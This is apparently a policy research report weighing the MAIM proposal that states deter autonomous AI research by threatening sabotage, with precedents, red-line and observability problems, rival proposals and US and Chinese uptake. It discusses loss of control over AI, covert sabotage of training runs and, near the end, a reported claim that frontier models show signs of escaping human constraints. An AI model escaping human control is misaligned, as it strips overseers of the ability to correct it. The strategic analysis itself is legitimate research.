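Since then more governments have published their own views, accepting some of the manual's rules and rejecting or modifying others. They disagree most sharply about its rule on violating sovereignty, under which a state can break international law by interfering with computers on another's territory even if it uses no force. In 2018 the British attorney general said he could find no such separate rule in current law. In 2019 the French defence ministry treated any state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty, and the Dutch government broadly endorsed the manual's version. In 2020 the US Defense Department's top lawyer saw too little consistent practice among states to support a general prohibition. Germany accepted the rule in 2021 but exempted operations with negligible effects.

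Governments also went beyond the Tallinn Manual. Most of its experts thought that a state could not lawfully take countermeasures on behalf of another state that had suffered a cyberattack, but Estonia said in 2019 that states could do so.

These differences are a practical problem for anyone proposing sabotage of AI projects. Suppose a state quietly corrupts a rival's training run without breaking any equipment. On the French view, this violates the rival's sovereignty, while on the British view it may be lawful unless it coerces the rival in matters that are the rival's own to decide. The manual helped by giving governments a shared vocabulary and a numbered list of points to accept or reject, but it did not get even these two allies to agree on what is unlawful.

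### Comparing the cases

The table compares these three cases with the 1972 treaty. Its entries for precision and fit are judgements that other readers might make differently.

| | Authors' former office | Official sponsor | Precision of the line | Fit with both rivals' interests | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence limits, 1972 | A few had held office; several gained it later | The US Air Force funded early research at RAND | Vague until governments fixed sites and interceptors | Good, once both sides doubted that defences would work | Fourth to sixth, until the American withdrawal in 2002 |
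| No first use, 1982 | Very senior | None | High | Poor: it suited Moscow, but Washington and Bonn feared it | First; NATO moved part of the way in 1990 |
| World without nuclear weapons, 2007 | Very senior | None | Low for the goal, higher for some steps | Good on theft, poor on arsenals | Fourth for the goal; fifth for some steps, with later reversals |
| Tallinn Manuals, 2013 and 2017 | Mostly scholars and military lawyers | A NATO-accredited centre, with Dutch help | Broad rules, disputed at the edges | Mixed: states want protection and freedom to act | Second to fourth, varying by state and rule |

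The four cases show that none of high office, a clear line or an official sponsor guarantees success. The 1982 proposal drew a clear line and came from people who had held high office, but it did not succeed. Governments that had helped to shape the Tallinn rules still accepted only some of them. A proposal can also become declared policy without a precise line, as the 2007 article did, but the policy then commits nobody to much.

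Four cases are too few to show which characteristic makes a proposal succeed. If each of the four characteristics in the table were a yes or no assigned by coin toss, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them matched success and failure in all four cases. Fit with both rivals' interests looks like the best candidate, but it is also the characteristic most open to hindsight bias. If Moscow had refused to limit missile defences in 1972, historians could have quoted Kosygin's objections as proof that the idea never suited Soviet interests.

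Even in the successful case, the 1972 treaty, the cause of the success is disputed. In his speech rejecting no first use, Haig credited Congress's support for an American missile-defence programme, which he thought had made Moscow negotiate seriously. Bundy and his co-authors, writing the same week, credited wide discussion of the kind they hoped to start. More generally, the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says there is some reason to doubt that nuclear strategists influenced policymakers as much as people often claim.

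All four cases are also famous, so they only partly correct for the tendency to remember only successes. For every article that drew a reply from a secretary of state within days, there must be many that no minister read. None of the four asked a government to make a new threat. Three asked states to limit or give up weapons or options, and the fourth, the manuals, described limits that the experts thought already existed. The four cases therefore offer no close precedent for proposing that states threaten one another with sabotage.

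## Does the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal give states one clear line?

Under the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, is an activity that should provoke sabotage. That gives governments a clear subject to discuss, but it doesn't specify when a project that is gradually becoming more automated becomes a target.

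### The case for sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the proposal in March 2025. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. In their argument, a state that loses control of such a system endangers everyone, and one that keeps control may gain weapons and economic power that nobody can match. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, so the three authors expect the rivals to disrupt the project before it is complete. A government that foresees this has less reason to start.

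The proposal describes an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, with wider hostilities at the top. The lower rungs give the target a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would explain the ladder to one another, discuss which projects they find threatening, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually inspect each other's facilities. Hendrycks later answered critics with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

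In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. The first claim is that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent). The second is that, if China expects this, it acts and sets American work back by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold.

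The result is sensitive to the inputs. If each claim were 80 per cent likely, it would be 51 per cent. The claims also depend on one another, as Delaney notes, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. A one-in-four chance is far too low to say that the proposal describes the world as it is, though it might make a cautious government hesitate.

### A description and a plan

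*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already exists and that states need only "recognize their strategic situation". This is hard to reconcile with its statement that each side's "readiness to maim must be common knowledge", and with its section on maintaining the regime. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting MAIM or recommending it.

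The two claims are compatible if one concerns exposure to attack and the other concerns what governments believe. Large data centres are exposed to attack today, whether or not anybody has written about it. But each government may not believe that its rival would attack, or be confident that the rival believes the same about it. A publication could help create those beliefs.

But Hendrycks and Khoja call the situation without further measures "unstructured preemption", and they say that rational states cannot avoid escalation unless they take cooperative measures. By their account, then, states already have a motive for conflict, and two governments that both recognise it may simply attack sooner. Stability has to come from explaining the escalation ladder, holding talks and carrying out inspections, which only governments can do. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no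 new treaty, which is true of the threats, but they also say that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. So stability requires more than recognition.

There is also little evidence for the prediction. In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, published *Refining MAIM*, a critique by David Abecassis. At the end, Abecassis asks why states had not already threatened or sabotaged each other's projects, beyond restricting exports. Perhaps no project had been advanced enough to provoke them. The absence of sabotage would then be consistent with the theory, but the theory would still lack supporting evidence.

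Abecassis had also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players act as governments during an AI race. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. A handful of games is weak evidence about real governments, but the players in these games used sabotage without deterring anyone.

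### Where the line falls

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish intelligence recursion from today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks's example of recursion, which Abecassis quotes, is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. An appendix to the original paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack among its critical capabilities, so a reader in a foreign ministry might think the proposal draws three lines, although recursion is clearly the main one.

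Full automation has a property that Schelling valued in a limit. There is only one point at which humans do none of the work, and nobody has to defend it against 80 or 90 per cent. Unfortunately, much of the acceleration may come before that point. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

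| Share of the research done by AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | Human work sets no limit |

A laboratory that kept a few people to approve experiments could reach 99 per cent without crossing the line. These figures are upper limits, because research also has to wait for computer runs to finish. Even so, a rival that held off until no humans were involved might act too late.

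Abecassis makes a similar objection, using the strategists' term "salami slicing" for progress in steps too small to justify a response. Abecassis derives seven conditions for successful deterrence from the literature. Three concern the red line: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the deterring state can both monitor it and communicate it clearly. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main weakness.

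Drawing the line earlier, at the creation of models that could automate research, doesn't remove the difficulty. A model that is good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so developers can approach the line without intending to. They also cannot predict a new model's abilities precisely, and those abilities can grow after training as people give the model better tools.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. If the projections are right, this addresses the fear that a recursion would be over in days. It does less to address salami slicing, because a rival can start planning its response only after it decides that a recursion has begun. If a recursion takes six months, spies need three to detect it, and ministers need two to agree on a response, the rival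 has one month left to act.

The MAIM proposal stays close to the underlying risk and is less concrete as a result. Some AI researchers see this trade-off in red lines more generally. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research are a good idea. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk. For example, a ban on running more than 1,000 AI agents at once would be concrete, but a laboratory could run 900 better ones. Another participant, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy.

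### What a rival can see

Even a well-defined line cannot deter if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold set out this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in *AI Frontiers*. Hendrycks, MAIM's lead author, edits *AI Frontiers*, so he was publishing one of the proposal's more serious critics.

Arnold worries most that chips, computing power and data centres, which spies can observe most easily, are poor guides to progress. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less than its American counterparts, and senior American policymakers said they were surprised. Research is also spread across many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than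 intelligence services can interpret it. Finally, a spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal the method too, so the target has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

Missed attempts and false alarms are both dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. Such false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large projects are attempting a recursion, and that intelligence services raise the alarm over 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if a state acted on every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit projects that were not attempting a recursion.

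Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that any race for superintelligence has this problem and that it is unfair to hold it against MAIM in particular. This is a reasonable defence against blame, since a government that had never heard of MAIM would still misread its rival's data centres. But Arnold was asking whether MAIM would work, and that depends on states being able to see the activity they are supposed to act on.

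The hope in the MAIM proposal is that inspections will eventually help, and that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly address this by suggesting that transparency measures could support earlier lines, with wider safety margins, if recursion proves too close to superintelligence. States could in principle start by threatening something they can already see, such as a very large new data centre, to obtain inspections that could then check for recursion. That would resolve the circularity, but the first line would have to be crude and visible, and Hendrycks and Khoja have not said where to put it. Abecassis thinks such broader threats would be unprecedented and that states would resist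 them as blackmail.

Better defences could also undo the arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that if advanced AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. A state that wants to support MAIM may therefore have to leave its own projects somewhat exposed. Delaney lists less than the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. Companies that fear theft by criminals as well as by governments would probably object.

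### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made it work. A nuclear strike crosses an unmistakable line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons survive to hit back, and almost nothing can stop them. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks a clear line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and that the other three features are uncertain.

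Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on sabotaging a threatening project before it is finished, not on retaliating after an attack. This answers two of the seven points. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, because no first strike has occurred. Deterrence also doesn't require the victim to know who is responsible, because a government that expects somebody to sabotage its project already has a reason not to start it. Attribution would still matter after the sabotage if the victim retaliated against the wrong country.

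The reply doesn't resolve the missing line, the poor visibility or the lack of mutual understanding, nor does it settle whether sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja note that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. Abecassis counters that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. These points suggest that sabotage could delay a determined state considerably but would be less likely to stop it.

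Dropping the comparison with mutual assured destruction would also lose the proposal some of its prominence, because mutual assured destruction is one of the few strategic ideas that officials in every nuclear state already know. Mazarr, however, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts that idea. In Mazarr's account, nuclear peace came from the inability of either side to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the rule.

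Hendrycks and Khoja draw a different comparison, between MAIM and American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That case resembles MAIM more closely in method but is less encouraging as an example of deterrence. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

### Whether both sides could accept it

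The most damaging objection to MAIM as a deterrent is that a state may save almost nothing by obeying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised it within days of the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that stopping an AI programme would leave a state essentially as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to stop.

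Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Escalating interference would show it how seriously its rivals took the race, and protecting its projects would use up money it could have spent on research. If it refused all talks, its rivals would at least know what they were facing. These benefits would help states resist a racer, but Rehman and colleagues had questioned whether anyone would be deterred from racing.

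Another part of the reply implies a better answer. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods such as recursion, which would leave a state free to develop AI in other ways. The state would then give up less by obeying than Rehman and colleagues assumed. Suppose it earns 6 from ordinary AI and would earn 16 if it also completed a recursion. If sabotage also ruined the data centres that ran its ordinary services, leaving it with only 1, it would be 5 worse off than if it had obeyed. By the threshold worked out earlier, a two-in-three chance of sabotage would deter it. If sabotage stopped only the recursion, the state would still earn 6, so it would lose nothing by trying.

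MAIM's deterrent effect therefore depends on damage that goes beyond the forbidden project. However, the proposal calls for limited attacks and remote data centres so that sabotage does not lead to war. Making sabotage safer also gives states less reason to fear it. Abecassis similarly expects that a regime based on spoiling particular projects would be too weak and would drift towards broader and more dangerous punishment.

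The leading state has further reasons to refuse. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could instead promise massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but it preserves the possibility of a decisive American victory, which MAIM would give up. China might not want the regime either. Mueller writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first, steal what it could and then put the technology to better use. A state with that plan would want American research to continue. Delaney observes that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage, because it has little prospect of catching up. A line that suited Washington and Beijing would also have to hold despite Moscow's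 interest in drawing it earlier.

Whether any of these governments would run such risks depends on how much they fear a rival's superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might allow its owner to escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find all at once, a state can keep its command systems off any network, and a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs in by sea. If Fearon is right, a state without superintelligence could still prevent its conquest, and sabotage that risked nuclear war would not be worth it. Delaney takes the same point seriously but still thinks it more likely than not that China would expect to be disempowered. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for stability than what it can do, so fear alone could lead a government to attack.

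The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to follow strategic realities, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks norms cannot change, but it doesn't show that they will change in time, or that the leading country will accept a rule that makes its laboratories legitimate targets.

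### Deliberate ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot down a jet, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO would never shoot one down.

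In a simple case, ambiguity deters better than precision. Suppose a state gains 1 for every ten percentage points of AI research that it automates, and knows only that its rival's line lies somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent, with every point equally likely. Each further ten points then adds a one-in-five chance of sabotage. If sabotage would cost the state 20, it faces an expected loss of 4 for a gain of 1, and it stops at 50 per cent. Had the rival announced a line at 75 per cent, it would have gone up to 75. (If sabotage cost only 4, the expected loss would be 0.8 per step, and the state would carry on to the end.)

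A focal point depends on both sides having the same line in mind. Suppose each government forms its own view of where the line lies, again anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent, and one of them has automated 75 per cent of its research. There is a one-in-four chance that it believes it has not crossed the line while its rival believes it has, and that disagreement could start a war.

The effect of ambiguity depends largely on whether it concerns the triggering event or the response. Abecassis uses American policy on Taiwan as an example of deterrence. Washington has long avoided saying whether it would fight for the island, but everyone would recognise an invasion. Similarly, a national blackout would be obvious, even if smaller attacks on the power grid are hard to classify. In both cases the central event would be unmistakable, and the uncertainty is mainly about the response. With intelligence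 recursion, the uncertainty extends to the event itself. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the law gets by with vague words like "reasonable", but courts decide afterwards what was reasonable, and no court could do that for two superpowers in the middle of a crisis.

The cyberattack example can also support the opposite conclusion. Wildeford and Delaney cite a very similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China not to attack American data centres. If vague nuclear threats have protected the power grid, they may also protect an AI project by deterring saboteurs.

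Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify the line in continuing talks. If talks fail, they say, the first acts of sabotage will show the target that it has crossed a line. Covert sabotage is poorly suited to this, because developers may blame a software error for a spoiled training run. Open attacks would be easier to understand but more escalatory. The reply succeeds as an argument about deterrence, because critics had asked for more precision than states usually have. But it relies on talks to define the line, which a published focal point was supposed to do.

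### Competing proposals

Governments looking for a line can also choose from a growing number of other texts, including two from the RAND researchers who first criticised MAIM. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Both would also gather better intelligence, keep up with each other technically, and make their societies harder to hurt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would be worth starting a war over.

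In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and to prepare countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy sets no limit on the pace of AI development, so it has no red line for a rival to cross.

MIRI would draw a line much earlier than Hendrycks and his co-authors. Abecassis suggests basing deterrence on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. In November 2025 MIRI researchers, including Abecassis, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training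 runs of more than 10^24 computing operations. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that the signatories of such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that would, among other things, let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

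| Proposal | The line | Who would enforce it | Could a foreign rival see a crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Fully autonomous AI research | Rival states, by sabotage | Only with good spies or inspectors |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs above 10^24 operations | A coalition led by the US and China | Partly, by tracking chips and data centres |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Attacks on another state's AI projects | Each state, by resilience and the ability to retaliate | Yes for open attacks, often not for covert ones |
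| Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout | None on AI development | None needed | Does not apply |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | No threshold yet | Governments, with tools still to be developed | Depends on the tools |
| Amodei's plan | Using a much stronger model to build the next before a waiting period ends | The US government | Not without access to the companies |

MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is the most precise of these lines, but a negotiator who disliked it would have respectable alternatives, since the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 and a California law uses 10^26. A fixed number also goes out of date as algorithms improve, as DeepSeek showed. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result fivefold each year, then after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took 25 times as much computation.

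Mazarr's line, "no attacks", is the easiest to state. Like the rule against any use of nuclear weapons, it sets the limit at zero, which needs no further definition. Missile strikes on data centres are also far outside what states now consider normal. The line is weaker against covert cyber operations, which states carry out routinely and can deny.

MAIM and the two RAND strategies give opposite meanings to the same behaviour, so governments cannot split the difference as they could if the proposals differed only over numbers. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want states to protect and disperse their AI facilities so that nobody gains by attacking. Under MAIM, a state that heavily shields its projects may look as though it is preparing a bid for dominance. Suppose Washington followed the RAND advice and moved its data centres underground to make war less likely, while Beijing followed Hendrycks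 and Khoja's account of MAIM. Beijing would then see the move as a reason to strike before the work was finished.

There is more agreement about which activity matters. MAIM, the employees' letter and Amodei's plan all single out AI systems that build better AI systems, although they call for different responses. One advantage of a waiting period over a ban on full autonomy is that an inspector could check when it begins and ends. The rule would still need to define "much stronger" and set the length of the wait. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own experiment, announced in the same essay, is a wait of 14 days.

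## Have governments adopted the proposal?

Officials in Washington and Beijing now voice some of the worries behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study several of them. But the two American documents closest to the proposal, a section of the annual defence law and a senator's letter about it, contain no threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. To adopt MAIM, a government would have to name an activity, such as intelligence recursion, and let its rivals know that it would disrupt any project pursuing it.

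Governments can set a limit on AI without making a threat of this kind. In November 2024, four months before MAIM appeared, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they attached no punishment for violating that limit.

Some policies also resemble *Superintelligence Strategy* without resembling MAIM, because deterrence is only one part of the paper. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments keep advanced chips away from dangerous actors and build up their own industries, as many other people had already recommended. American limits on chip exports to China date from 2022 and apply whether or not China automates its AI research. They may slow China down, but they give it no reason to stop at any particular point.

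### From a Senate hearing to a Pentagon committee

On 25 March 2025, about three weeks after the proposal came out, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cyber operations. Nobody named MAIM in the spoken testimony (*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025), although the hearing was a natural occasion to bring it up. One of the three witnesses, Dan Tadross, worked for Scale AI, whose chief executive had co-written the proposal. Tadross asked for better use of military data, faster purchasing and AI agents to do the work of junior staff officers.

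Jim Mitre of RAND came closest to the subject when he described to the senators five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks, could pose for national security. One was a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to hit back through cyberspace. Another was that a race for dominance might trigger conflict, with miscalculations leading to "preemptive strategies". Mitre presented pre-emption purely as a danger, whereas under MAIM the prospect of it is meant to keep states from racing.

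Asked how the United States could manage the risks without slowing down, Mitre recommended steps that included planning for contingencies such as a loss of control over AI or a surprise Chinese lead. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, seems to have wanted such planning too. In July he introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). A similar provision, which called it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", became law in December as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

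The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The law requires the committee to forecast how AGI might arrive, write a policy for the Pentagon's use of it, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies".

That last phrase does not cover MAIM, because the law ties it to defending against adversaries' *use* of advanced AI, not their *development* of it. On adversaries' development of AGI, the law requires only an assessment. Section 1535 does not mention sabotage, red lines or deterrence.

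Congress has therefore brought AGI to the third level on the scale of uptake, official process, but MAIM has not reached any level, judging by the text. The committee is also hard to attribute to the MAIM proposal, because Rounds had heard Mitre recommend planning of roughly this kind and several other groups were urging Congress to take AGI seriously. As with the missile-defence talks of the 1960s, the timing fits more than one explanation.

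In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, sent the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a list of questions for the committee. The letter, printed in full in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), covers almost everything a government would need to know before adopting MAIM.

| What MAIM requires | What Banks asked |
|---|---|
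| An activity to forbid | Could "recursive improvement" give one side a lasting lead, and is China aiming for it? |
| A way to see it | Could the United States detect secret data centres from their power use, cooling or chip deliveries? |
| A way to stop it | How might China disable or manipulate American AI development, and what defences exist? |
| Knowledge of the rival's fears | How do Chinese scientists and policymakers think about superintelligence? |
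| A threat | Nothing |

Banks's question about sabotage is defensive because it concerns sabotage by China. Analysts who worked out how China could ruin an American training run would also learn a good deal about how to ruin a Chinese one, but Banks does not ask for that in the letter. Banks also does not name MAIM. "Recursive improvement" means much the same as "intelligence recursion", but the idea of machines that design better machines dates from the 1960s, so the similar wording is no evidence of borrowing.

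Banks's next steps suggest a different use for the idea. In May he wrote to several cabinet members and other senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI, according to his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). In June he urged agencies to take self-improving AI into account in any voluntary federal testing of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). The companies most likely to volunteer for such tests are American. Banks was treating recursive self-improvement as a hazard to look for at home, which doesn't require threatening a foreign power.

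It is unclear how seriously the Pentagon has taken the committee. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee had met, or that the Pentagon had set it up by the legal deadline of 1 April. They note that the Pentagon did not have to announce either step. The law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and they estimate that it might meet only three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

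An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would go further, creating an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon to study what AGI means for national security and prepare for it. That would strengthen the official process, but preparing for AGI is compatible with almost any policy towards China, including Mazarr's proposal that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

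### Washington's declared aim

While Congress was ordering studies, the Trump administration declared a policy that fits badly with MAIM. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 called for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, among other fields. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy calls the spread of AI through the armed forces "a race". Basumallik and colleagues also quote it as saying that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

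Under MAIM, a bid for dominance provokes sabotage, so a government that accepted the arrangement would have good reason not to announce one, particularly in documents that Chinese officials are sure to read. But "dominance" in these texts may mean selling the most chips and fielding the best military software, which is far from the monopoly on superintelligence that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. A country can also race for the lead while planning to sabotage any rival that gets close, but that would be one-sided coercion, and MAIM is supposed to be mutual.

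The National Defense Strategy, also from January 2026, aims to deter China through strength without seeking confrontation. This is a general policy of deterrence. A promise to deter attacks on Taiwan or American bases does not specify which AI projects Beijing must avoid.

President Trump's remarks on AI regulation have varied. In May 2026 he called off a signing ceremony for an order on AI security because he disliked the draft. According to Fortune (2026), he said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed in June set up a process for companies to voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models with the government. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not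 leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These remarks matter for deterrence because MAIM's threat depends on how much a state fears its rival's project. A Chinese official who took the "hoax" remark at face value would conclude that Washington was unlikely to run that risk over an intelligence recursion. The later remarks show more concern about AI, but that concern is mostly about American companies and how far to regulate them.

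The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump created in October does not appear to signal support for MAIM, despite its name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer as well as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It is also supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

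The White House's AI task force followed an executive order and a voluntary accord with the industry in late September, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The force started under a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This warning is a threat of a sort, but it is aimed at AI companies. The force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

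The US government's use of the term "super intelligence" is weak evidence that it has adopted the proposal. Trump uses the term as a new label for AI in general, not for the superhuman AI that Hendrycks and his co-authors meant. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has followed him, although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said that only the name had changed and that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Borrowed wording counts as the second level of uptake only if it keeps some of the original meaning. Searches of government documents for "superintelligence" will now return many false matches.

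### Shared worry

Politicians of both American parties now express fear of advanced AI. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked experts whether the race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Dave Min, a Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not act. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also raised a wide range of other worries, including chatbots that handle sensitive government data, faked pornographic images and AI's energy use. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned them that the country could lose its competitive edge.

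Concern about AI has also grown in Chinese official texts. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published a second version of their AI safety framework, which gave more attention to the risk of people losing control of AI. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

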